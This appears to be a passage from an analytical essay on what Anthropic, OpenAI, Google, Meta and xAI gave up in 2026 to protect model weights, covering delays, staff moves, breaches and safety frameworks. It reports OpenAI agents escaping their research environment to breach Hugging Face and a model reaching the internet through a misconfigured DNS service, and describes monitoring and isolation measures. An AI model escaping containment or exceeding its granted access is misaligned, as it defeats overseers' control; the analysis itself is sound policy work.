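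The clusters look like progress towards the isolated networks that Anthropic was considering in 2025, though the public description is too general to place them on RAND's scale. They protect a model best before its release, because once Anthropic sells a model widely, it relies on data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It has committed to using these companies for years. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. These contracts total $252 billion, so it would now be extremely expensive for Anthropic to move the weights into its own buildings, which would have settled the 2025 dispute about its cloud partners.

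Anthropic is also replacing some software from outside suppliers with versions it develops itself, using Claude to speed up the work. An attacker who slips malicious code into a popular package can reach every company that installs it, and Anthropic avoids that risk for each package it replaces. The new software may have other vulnerabilities, since fewer people check private code for mistakes and Anthropic will have to maintain it.

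Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *AI thinks different* (Birchler, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the number is representative of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. Birchler, a designer who writes about technology, agrees, saying it is nowhere near the highest he has seen from companies that used Mythos to scan for flaws. Some of those companies had already been through formal audits and paid outsiders to report bugs.

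The count is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were, since an "issue" could be a careless setting on a test server or a route to the weights. The cost of fixing them is also hard to estimate. 18,000 fixes would take about 10 person-years if each took an hour of staff time, and about 80 if each took a working day. At $400,000 per person-year (an invented figure), that is between $4 million and $32 million, and less if Claude wrote most of the fixes. Some of these flaws presumably already existed in 2025, when Anthropic described itself as highly protected against criminals, which is a reason to discount that claim somewhat. But the count alone doesn't show that any of the flaws would have let a thief reach the weights.

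### Where the reassigned staff went

In the months before the essay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects indefinitely. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that this second group came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models), the teams that advance frontier capabilities.

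Reassigning engineers to security is a bigger sacrifice than hiring, because it leaves fewer people working on the next model. Anthropic could easily afford more salaries, since it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi. Experienced people and time were much scarcer than money.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the prospectus. A hundred people are 1.9 per cent of that. If "dozens" meant 50, the two groups together came to 150 people, or 2.8 per cent. In 2025 Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security and related areas, or 265 to 530 people out of 5,300. If 265 people were already doing that work, adding 150 would be an increase of 57 per cent.

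But the transferred staff went to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and the reports on the essay give no breakdown. Alignment work does little to prevent theft of model weights. Monitoring can catch a thief but also catches misbehaving models and customers, and safeguards are mostly meant to stop misuse by customers. If the 150 had split evenly among the four, about 38 would have gone to security, or 0.7 per cent of the workforce, and some of those would have worked on containing agents. The number guarding the weights could easily have been 20, but it could also have been 80, since the company gave weight security as a main purpose of the delay. Either way, the figure of 150 mostly measures Anthropic's concern about its models in general.

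The transfers also overlap with the delay. A pretraining researcher whose run won't start until January has less to do in December, so Anthropic loses less work by lending him to the security team that month than it would in the middle of a run. Adding the full value of his time to the full value of the lost weeks would count some of the same work twice. The overlap is smaller for staff who moved indefinitely, and there is hardly any for inference staff, whose work continued as long as customers were using the models.

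### Whether the prospectus and the essay describe the same delay

The prospectus had mentioned a delay five weeks before Amodei's essay did. Tech Trenches quotes it as saying Anthropic had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a new frontier base model "for more than a month". The stated purpose was to better protect weights and, according to NDTV, other intellectual property from theft. The essay describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, meant to improve both the security of the weights and the model's alignment.

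These are probably the same delay. Both concern the start of pretraining for a new frontier model, six weeks is more than a month, and a decision to skip a November start would have been recent in late October. Amodei was also trying to show how much Anthropic was prepared to give up, so he would have had good reason to mention both delays if there had been two. Tech Trenches treats them as one, but this is an inference from their similarity, and no public statement from Anthropic seems to confirm it.

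The main reason for doubt is that NDTV says training had already paused for more than a month. If that is literally true, Anthropic might have moved the run from September to November and then again to January. The total delay would be at least ten weeks, and any cost estimate based on six weeks would be much too low. But the wording Tech Trenches quotes could equally describe a decision about the coming weeks, and NDTV also writes that Anthropic "had delayed" pretraining.

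Assuming a single delay, its length is uncertain too. It would be six weeks if the start moved from 20 November to 1 January, and thirteen if it moved from 1 November to 31 January. By early December no more than about five weeks could have passed, so Anthropic had not yet delayed the run by even six weeks. Daily Sabah quotes Amodei's promise to extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic could also shorten the delay, and nobody outside the company would be in a position to object.

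The prospectus gives theft as the only reason, while the essay gives both theft and alignment. Perhaps the alignment work came later, or Anthropic thought investors would understand the loss of a valuable asset more easily than a worry about an AI's values. According to thezvi, the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary problem, which fits the second explanation. I would give the prospectus more weight than the essay as evidence that theft was a real motive, because misleading investors is a serious matter.

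 The alignment work may still have needed some of the same weeks, and to that extent protecting the weights added nothing to the delay.

### What six weeks might have cost

The figures that reporters took from the prospectus don't include a separate security budget, so an outsider has to start from Anthropic's total spending on computing. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026. Over 26 weeks, $7.3 billion is about $280 million a week, or $1.7 billion for six weeks. The figure for November was probably higher, because the company was growing fast. If weekly spending had risen by half since the spring, six weeks would come to $2.5 billion.

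That would be the cost of the delay only if every chip had stood idle, which didn't happen. Anthropic went on selling its existing models, and the chips that serve customers kept working. Rojas quotes a footnote in the essay saying that smaller research projects also continued and would recover "some (but far from all) of the delay". A more realistic estimate multiplies the $1.7 billion by the share of computing that the run would have used, and then by the part of that share which went to waste:

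cost = total computing spend × share reserved for the run × fraction wasted

If the run would have taken 30 per cent of Anthropic's computing, and the company found good uses for half of that during the delay, the waste would be $1.7 billion × 0.3 × 0.5, or about $250 million. Both percentages are invented. The fraction wasted could be close to zero if customers wanted more capacity than Anthropic had. But most of its big cloud contracts can't be cancelled, so it couldn't save money by switching the machines off.

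The delay may have cost Anthropic more in postponed revenue than in wasted computing. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would have raised that by 10 per cent, a six-week delay would postpone almost $800 million of sales. Anthropic would lose some of those sales permanently if a rival's release then shortened the time its model was the best available. But Anthropic was also holding back general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. If that would have delayed the next model's release by six weeks anyway, the late start to training cost the company much less.

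Daily Sabah reports that Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because only a few months usually separate the top American developers and their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Losing six weeks may also mean losing more progress than it used to. METR spent much of the autumn inside Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the pace, six weeks of lost work would equal 12 weeks at the old pace.

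A China hawk might object that the delay gave up part of the lead Anthropic wanted to protect. If that lead is nine months, or 39 weeks, and a theft would erase all of it, a six-week delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of a theft by about 15 percentage points. If continuing research recovers two of the six weeks, a reduction of about 10 points is enough. Those are large reductions to expect from a few weeks' work. But the better security would also protect later models, and this calculation leaves out what a thief could do with the model besides catching up.

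### Doubts about the delay

The main objection in Tech Trenches is that outsiders never saw the original November schedule and may not see the run begin. Tech Trenches still argues that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That reasoning seems right about the delay, but the legal risk is weaker evidence of the motive, since an investor would find it much easier to show that a delay never happened than that a real one had a different purpose. Companies also have a legal incentive to list every conceivable danger among their risk factors, and Anthropic's ran to about 94 pages, so including it there doesn't show that the company expected the delay to hurt it.

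Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan collection of hostile reactions, reprints the accusation that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the failure as restraint. Anthropic had told investors in October about a deliberate delay, which counts against the crudest version of the accusation, that it reached the end of November unprepared and made up an excuse. But it could still have known by October that the chips or the data would be late, and used time it was going to lose anyway for security work.

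Others suspect that the announcement was meant to help the company's shares. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, after raising $81 billion, and published the essay 11 days later. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent that Monday. Tech Trenches concludes that investors didn't see the six-week delay as a cost, but notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the essay. If Anthropic had wanted the delay to help sell shares, it would also have made more sense to publish the essay before the listing. Before the listing, investors had instead read a warning that training pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

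Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. Freedom Bunker quotes Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, as responding, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Amodei argues more broadly that the company has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. The Mythos delay was nearly three times as long as the pretraining delay, but its purpose was to limit what users might do with the model's hacking skills. TVN24's Polish-language *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI* reports that Amodei admitted to "costly delays", which also concern models that Anthropic held back from release or internal use. His best examples of sacrifice are therefore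 about misuse, and the pretraining delay is the main one that concerns theft.

A delay can also be part of a racing strategy. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argued the day before the essay that Anthropic's actions show it plans to reach, as fast as possible, the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expected that lead to be less than a month. If so, a six-week delay would use up the whole lead, and Anthropic was either less worried about falling behind than its critics think or more confident of its position. The prospectus gives the critics some support. In thezvi's reading, it plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and, apart from admitting evaluators, treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together.

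Those evaluators could settle some of this by checking the original schedule, the work done during the delay and when training starts. So far their access has been limited. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and thezvi writes in his review of the November essay that the developers haven't delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. Good lab security requires that kind of secrecy, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to confirm what Anthropic gave up to improve its security.

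## OpenAI from the 2023 breach to the 2026 security sprints

In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI's Slack, a workplace messaging service, and took details of GPT-4. The company said the intruder had reached only channels open to all staff, according to a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. That is partly reassuring, because model weights take up terabytes and wouldn't be kept in a chat channel, and as far as is known the hacker took none. But it also means that every employee, and anyone who took over a single employee's account, could read research secrets about GPT-4 that were worth stealing. The obvious remedy was to let fewer employees see those secrets, which would have made OpenAI somewhat less open.

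### Aschenbrenner's memo and the years after it

That same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and he later wrote about this in public essays. After the break-in he shared the memo with some members of the board. Reuters attributes this account to three unnamed people.

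Others had complained before him. Five unnamed people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of those employees came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. If this is right, OpenAI's leaders had heard warnings that an actual intrusion then supported, so what they did next is a fair test of how much they would pay to prevent a worse one.

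Little of what OpenAI did next is public. Dane Stuckey joined as chief information security officer in October 2024, 10 to 21 months after the break-in, depending on when in 2023 it happened. His salary is a trivial expense for OpenAI. The budget and authority that came with the job matter much more, and the company hasn't disclosed them. In 2025, according to press reports, OpenAI tightened internal access to sensitive research. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources have since said that it restricts such access, but neither has said how many people lost access or how much this slowed their work.

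OpenAI also announced security work in 2025. In March it wrote that it was strengthening the infrastructure under its AI agents and adding controls to detect harmful behaviour quickly. In December it reported that its models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises, had risen from 27 to 76 per cent in three months. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), it promised to invest more in safeguards in response. OpenAI had publicly recognised the danger, but it extended its monitoring to every training and test run in which models used tools only after an incident in July 2026.

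### Staff warnings and the company's replies

Two long news reports on staff complaints appeared in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), in the New York Times, relied on two employees and a set of internal messages. Reuters published the second report five weeks later. Almost all the insiders spoke anonymously, so the table gives the basis for each claim and OpenAI's reply.

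| Claim | Basis | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Executives ignored warnings about poorly monitored tests because they wanted to release models on time | Two unnamed employees, and messages that the New York Times saw | It takes such concerns seriously but recognises "a need to move faster" |
| Anyone with access to the code could see details of many unrelated projects | Five unnamed people | It keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, and the shared repository contains no weights |
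| OpenAI didn't regularly review its internal tools for security, including the sandboxes for testing models | Three unnamed people | It now reviews them regularly |
| Some staff concluded that management put competition ahead of security | Five unnamed people | It invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states |

OpenAI's replies don't refute most of the claims. OpenAI comes close to admitting that it didn't always review its tools regularly when it says that it does so now. Its claim to invest heavily would answer the last complaint well if it included a figure, but OpenAI hasn't published its security budget.

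OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, known as a monorepo. It told Reuters that the monorepo doesn't contain the weights or other critical details of its models, and that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls. If so, a spy who copied the entire monorepo couldn't run any of OpenAI's models but might learn a good deal about how to train one. The staff complaint could still be true, because "much of" leaves room for sensitive projects that any engineer could read about. It is also unclear from OpenAI's reply how many people can access the weights.

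The same arrangement also became riskier because an AI agent can now search the whole monorepo. Reuters notes that the monorepo was dense and complicated, which may have put off some attackers in the past.

Five people may not be representative of a company as large as OpenAI, and some may hold grudges. But the messages that the New York Times saw are stronger evidence than anyone's recollections, and a few critics gave their names. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI seemed to have had very bad security, though he didn't think other AI companies were much better. OpenAI also has a motive to sound reassuring, since it plans to sell shares to the public.

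### Two break-ins in July 2026

OpenAI's agents had to get through OpenAI's own research systems before they could break into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that they combined several weaknesses, including previously unknown flaws and passwords that had leaked online. OpenAI learned of the attack only a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). This was a failure of containment, but it also suggests weak protection against theft, because a company that doesn't notice its own agents leaving might not notice a theft either.

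The other break-in that month was much closer to what a spy would do. Three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm, used one of Anthropic's models to get into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some of the company's internal systems, including its monorepo (a shared code repository), and then told OpenAI. One of them, Mohan Pedhapati, said the hack could have given him full access to the company's Slack, which the 2023 hacker had read, and asked Frenkel and colleagues, "Why are you using Slack to build your nuclear Manhattan projects?"

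OpenAI responded very differently to these two events. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some of its most valuable training for two weeks. After Hacktron's report, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

Some of the difference is reasonable. Hacktron's researchers did no harm and reported what they found, while OpenAI's agents attacked another company and drew the White House's attention. The reward also doesn't show what OpenAI spent on repairs, and the company told Reuters that it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. It has since made Hacktron a partner, and Zhang writes in *Partnering with OpenAI* that Hacktron will concentrate on OpenAI's connections with outside services. Even so, $6,500 is very little for a working route into a frontier developer's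 source code. A foreign intelligence agency would presumably have valued that route at many times as much.

### What the training pauses cost

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work job by job to decide what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that meeting the company's new standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount.

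The new defences failed on 20 September, when a model in training got limited access to the internet through a misconfigured DNS service (DNS looks up internet addresses). OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Added to the two weeks in the summer, that makes 25 days, but the two halts covered different work, so OpenAI did not necessarily lose 25 days on any one model. At the end of September it also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because its researchers had raised security concerns. It still had a new model to sell, as its *Security* page lists a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Sol, among its latest.

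OpenAI had already made these sacrifices when it wrote about them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards. But OpenAI paused mainly to contain its agents and improve their alignment, whereas Anthropic gave protecting its weights as a reason for its own six-week delay.

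OpenAI has published a figure for one recurring cost, the computing it uses to monitor its models. It now runs detectors on everything its most capable models produce during training and tests with tools, and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. It estimates that this uses computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference computing it monitors. At that rate, monitoring a hypothetical $500 million of computing a year would cost another $100 million. The system checks for data theft, among other things, so it might catch an agent that tried to copy its own weights to an outside server, but it wouldn't catch an engineer who copied them by hand.

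Cutting the training clusters off from the internet probably does more against theft. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company adopted this policy because it couldn't rely on sandboxes alone to contain its agents. A thief who gets into such a cluster has to get past the same barrier to take the weights out. This resembles the isolated network on RAND's SL5 list, but only for part of a model's life, because OpenAI has to move the weights elsewhere before customers can use them. The policy would also be fairly expensive to undo, since OpenAI says it significantly restructured its research systems to put it in place.

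### The security conditions for Astra

OpenAI tightened its security because of what GPT-6 Astra could do; the model was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's RSP, has a "Critical" level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. The next day it paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet a new set of security requirements.

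OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among those requirements. Some of the work may therefore have been paused until the weights were better protected, which makes this the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI giving up time partly to prevent theft. It is impossible to say how much time, because the other requirements, such as isolated testing environments and restricted access to tools, are mostly for containing agents, and eleven days later a "significant number" of jobs were still paused without any breakdown of what each one lacked.

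OpenAI also hasn't said which kind of encryption it added. Encrypting weights in storage is cheap and protects them if someone steals a disk. But an intruder who controls the machine can still copy the weights while the model is running, unless the company uses confidential computing, which RAND found unready in 2024.

When OpenAI explained on 1 September why it considered Astra safe to release, it named two ways the model could cause severe harm through hacking. Malicious people could use it, or it could act without authorisation. *Path to Astra* (2026) doesn't discuss theft of the weights as a third way.

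The safeguards OpenAI described for malicious users wouldn't stop someone who stole Astra's weights. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, and the model refused 91.5 per cent of them in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But a thief could train the refusals away, as with any stolen model, and run Astra without OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring. The case for releasing Astra depends on the weights staying with OpenAI. OpenAI may protect them well and prefer not to explain how, but it gave the public very little reason to believe they would stay there, even though it believed the model could break into hardened systems on its own.

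### Moving a quarter of the engineers

Reuters reported, citing one unnamed person, that in August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. OpenAI has since confirmed something similar. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026), the company says 25 per cent of its product engineers took part in a security sprint, a short, concentrated effort to find and fix weaknesses. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* describes a still smaller commitment, in which OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time.

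The sprint's cost depends heavily on which description is right. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many engineers it moved or for how long, so the inputs here are all invented: the quarter was 200 engineers, each costs $400,000 a year, and the sprint lasted four weeks. If they all worked on security full-time, OpenAI gave up 800 weeks of work, or about $6.2 million. If each spent one day a week on it, OpenAI gave up 160 weeks, or about $1.2 million.

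OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* gives the closest figure to a head count, reporting that a recent sprint, probably the same one, mobilised more than 250 people and covered over 100 service areas. These included security and research staff, so presumably fewer than 250 or so were product engineers. If they were a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers, the company had at most about 1,000 in total. At the same invented salary, 250 people working full-time would cost $1.9 million a week, which OpenAI could easily afford. Any delay to its products would have mattered more, because the company told staff that the sprint took precedence over "everything except critical business operations". It hasn't said whether the sprint delayed any products.

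The participants used OpenAI's models to look for flaws and its coding tool, Codex, to write all the patches. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI was also collecting existing findings into a shared list, so some of the 53 may have been already known. If so, the company had been short of people to fix them, and it could have done the same work without a sprint by reassigning a few engineers earlier.

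Outsiders can't tell how many of the flaws were in systems close to the model weights. A search across hundreds of systems would include customer accounts, payment pages and office software, where a careful technology company should be fixing urgent flaws anyway. OpenAI also gave up nothing permanently, because the engineers could go back to their products when the sprint ended. The company has since been building an automated process to keep finding and fixing flaws, which may last longer and should need fewer people.

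### The recording device in the conference room

In late September, OpenAI's security team found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco and reported it to the FBI. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, and OpenAI fired him the same day. Prosecutors allege that he wrapped the device in toilet paper and hid it in the room's television, and that the security team found a second device in his unattended bag, according to ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office*. According to a court filing cited by Reuters, he also used an internal AI tool to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture.

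Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, says the allegations are wholly out of character. In The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026), he stresses that prosecutors charged his client under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government. It isn't clear that the device recorded anything. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that Alfozan improperly accessed or extracted weights, source code or customer data.

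If the allegations are true, he was after executives' conversations, which were protected by cameras and a security team that looked behind the television, but would not have been protected by encrypted weights or an isolated cluster. OpenAI was already paying for both the cameras and the team before the incident, so in this case its spending on protection came first, though nobody has said how long the device was there. The case also points to a convenience the company hadn't given up, since prosecutors say an engineer used an internal tool to find out about executives' movements.

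### The sprint announced on 2 November

On 2 November OpenAI announced that it was planning its next security sprint, this time with researchers from Cathedral Systems, a security start-up. Cathedral had attracted attention a few days earlier by getting into some of Anthropic's internal systems. OpenAI published the announcement after Reuters asked it to comment on the staff complaints. It gave no date for the sprint to begin, and as of early November the sprint had cost the company almost nothing.

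In the announcement, OpenAI also promised larger rewards for people who report flaws. KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* reports that average payments for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled, and that an exceptional flaw can now earn its finder $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses. The $100,000 basic maximum is about 15 times what Hacktron received. It would still be cheap for OpenAI, which could pay 20 awards of $172,000 for less than $3.5 million. The top rewards are for flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and the service through which businesses use the models. Finding these flaws can help protect OpenAI's internal code as well as its customers, since Hacktron reached that code through employees' ChatGPT accounts.

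### Daybreak's billion dollars

The largest sum in OpenAI's 2026 security announcements, $1 billion, is for protecting other organisations rather than OpenAI's own lab. India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* describes it as subsidised access to AI over six months for organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives outside organisations AI tools for finding and fixing flaws in their software. *Daybreak* (2026) includes web browsers and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, among its examples.

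The programme may well be worth the money. A power company that fixes its software is safer from hackers, including those using a stolen model. But the programme doesn't make OpenAI's weights harder to steal, except where OpenAI uses the same software. It may also cost OpenAI less than a billion dollars. If computing costs OpenAI 40 cents for each dollar of access it gives away, and customers use the whole allowance, the programme costs $400 million, some of which OpenAI may get back when customers start paying.

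Even at that lower figure, Daybreak would far exceed the rest of OpenAI's visible spending on its own defences, so it would make up most of any lab security total that included it. At the invented salary, the 250 people in the August sprint would have to work on security full-time for four years to cost $400 million, and for ten years to cost $1 billion.

### Whether spending came before or after incidents

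OpenAI made most of its visible sacrifices after security incidents. The two-week pause and expanded monitoring followed the attack on Hugging Face, and the 11-day halt followed the escape in September. OpenAI moved the engineers in August, after both of the July break-ins. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports OpenAI's objection that the August measures were part of a broader tightening and not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach. The objection is fair about Astra, since OpenAI paused work on that model because of test results, under a framework it had first published in 2023. But the pause came less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, when it had good reason to be careful.

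Judging OpenAI by dates alone is a little unfair. An incident forces a company to explain its security measures, so the spending that follows becomes public, while earlier spending often doesn't. OpenAI may have spent heavily between 2023 and 2026 without disclosing it. Its annual security budgets for those years would show whether it did, even without details that could help an attacker.

The kind of incident, as well as its timing, seems to have affected how OpenAI responded. The company gave up weeks of training after its agents escaped, but there is no public sign that it delayed a model after the 2023 breach or Hacktron's report. Loss of control also brought outside pressure. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

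OpenAI then announced agreements with four outside evaluators, partly to meet a commitment to the White House. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. This should help show whether OpenAI can control its agents, but it also gives more people access to material a spy would want. Intruders looking for frontier models had already targeted one of the four, METR, in May.

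## Google, Meta and xAI: stated commitments and known spending

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they moved engineers and postponed training, at least partly for security. Google, Meta and xAI have published much less about what they gave up. Most of the evidence on them comes from their safety frameworks, their counterparts to Anthropic's RSP. All three companies issued new versions between April and June 2026.

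### What the frameworks promise

| | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of version | 17 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
| RAND level | SL2 with additions, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do | None | None |
| Attackers named | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, at the lowest level | "Internal and external threat actors" | Sophisticated non-state groups, insiders, state-sponsored attackers |
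| Main loophole | Google may judge weaker security adequate | At the top level, only what is "commercially practicable" | No statement of how hard theft must be |
| Depends on competitors | Yes | No such condition on security | No such condition on security |

Google is the only one of the three to use RAND's scale. It first recommended security levels for particular capabilities in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) has three levels. Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could cause severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as a dedicated insider-risk team and background checks. Google recommends SL3 once its models have made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and SL4 once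 a model can replace any of its AI research teams at about the same cost.

Google is unusually open about the security it doesn't want to pay for. It accepts that well-resourced states might be interested in a model that greatly helps with hacking, but it expects society could adapt after a theft, partly through automated defences. It concludes that stronger security and "the resulting costs to innovation" are probably not warranted. That may be right about hacking, but a China hawk would object to the theft even if American companies could patch their software in time.

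The levels are also recommendations for the whole field. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures. This is reasonable, since RAND meant the lists only as guidance, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the higher standard for misuse but objects that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone else.

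Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets security commitments by risk level. For "high" risk models, Meta promises stricter control over access to the weights and protection against theft and tampering. For "critical" risk models, where continued development alone could contribute to a catastrophe, it promises stricter access controls only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The "high" level has no such qualification, so Meta's promise is looser for the more dangerous models. Meta doesn't define how large a financial loss would make protection impracticable.

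Meta does explain why strict security is expensive. It considers tight limits on access to the weights "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because a larger team has to work with the model. In the previous version, Meta's response to a critical model was "Stop". It has replaced this with "Develop with Mitigations", and will continue if it has validated that its safeguards bring the risk down to a moderate level. So Meta identified the sacrifice that strong security would require and then gave itself a way to avoid making it. (Meta also publishes the weights of some models, and for those theft isn't a concern.)

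xAI (2026) promises to maintain a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop, including state-sponsored ones, and to review the goal every year, but it doesn't specify how likely the defences should be to stop them. It lists encrypted weights, access based on an employee's role, and monitoring for unauthorised transfers. It bases its controls on NIST 800-171, a US government standard for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information, supported by SOC 2 audits, which business customers commonly ask for. A company that wants government and corporate customers would probably need much of this anyway, so these commitments show little about what xAI would pay specifically to protect weights.

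### Promises that depend on competitors

Google stresses that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Google DeepMind describes its recommendations in general as "of limited social utility" unless everyone follows them, because a thief who can't steal Google's model may be able to steal an equally capable one elsewhere.

In an example with invented probabilities, four developers have equally capable models, and each independently faces a 20 per cent chance of a theft in a given year. The chance that at least one model gets stolen is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 5 per cent, the overall chance falls to 51 per cent. If all four do so, it falls to 19 per cent. The first developer to improve its security reduces the overall chance by about 8 percentage points, and the last reduces it by about 13. A real thief would also look for the easiest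 target, which makes acting alone even less useful than in this example.

Google has a point when developers' models are equally capable. If one developer is clearly ahead, no other developer has a substitute for its weights, so protecting them is valuable whatever the others do. The argument also leaves out Google's own losses. A company whose model is stolen faces a new competitor, even if the thief could have stolen from another company instead.

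The condition makes the promise weak evidence of willingness to pay, because Google has no obligation until its competitors act, and Google decides whether they have done enough. The same promise could come from a company willing to spend a billion dollars on SL4 alongside its rivals or from one that never expects to spend the money.

A second clause matters more in practice because it can excuse Google from its own recommended levels. Google may treat a model's security as adequate if its protections "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" of similar capability or risk. If every developer adopted this rule while at SL2, each could justify staying there by citing the others. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. They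 found similar clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, though Anthropic put its 2025 standard into effect without waiting for other developers.

A conditional promise could be strong evidence if it were harder to escape. For example, Google could sign a contract to reach SL4 by a set date once three named competitors had signed too, with an outside auditor judging compliance. It could also support a law requiring the same security from everyone, which would remove its objection to going first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) recommended that Google bring its public-policy positions into line with its leaders' stated safety commitments.

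### The engineer who copied Google's trade secrets

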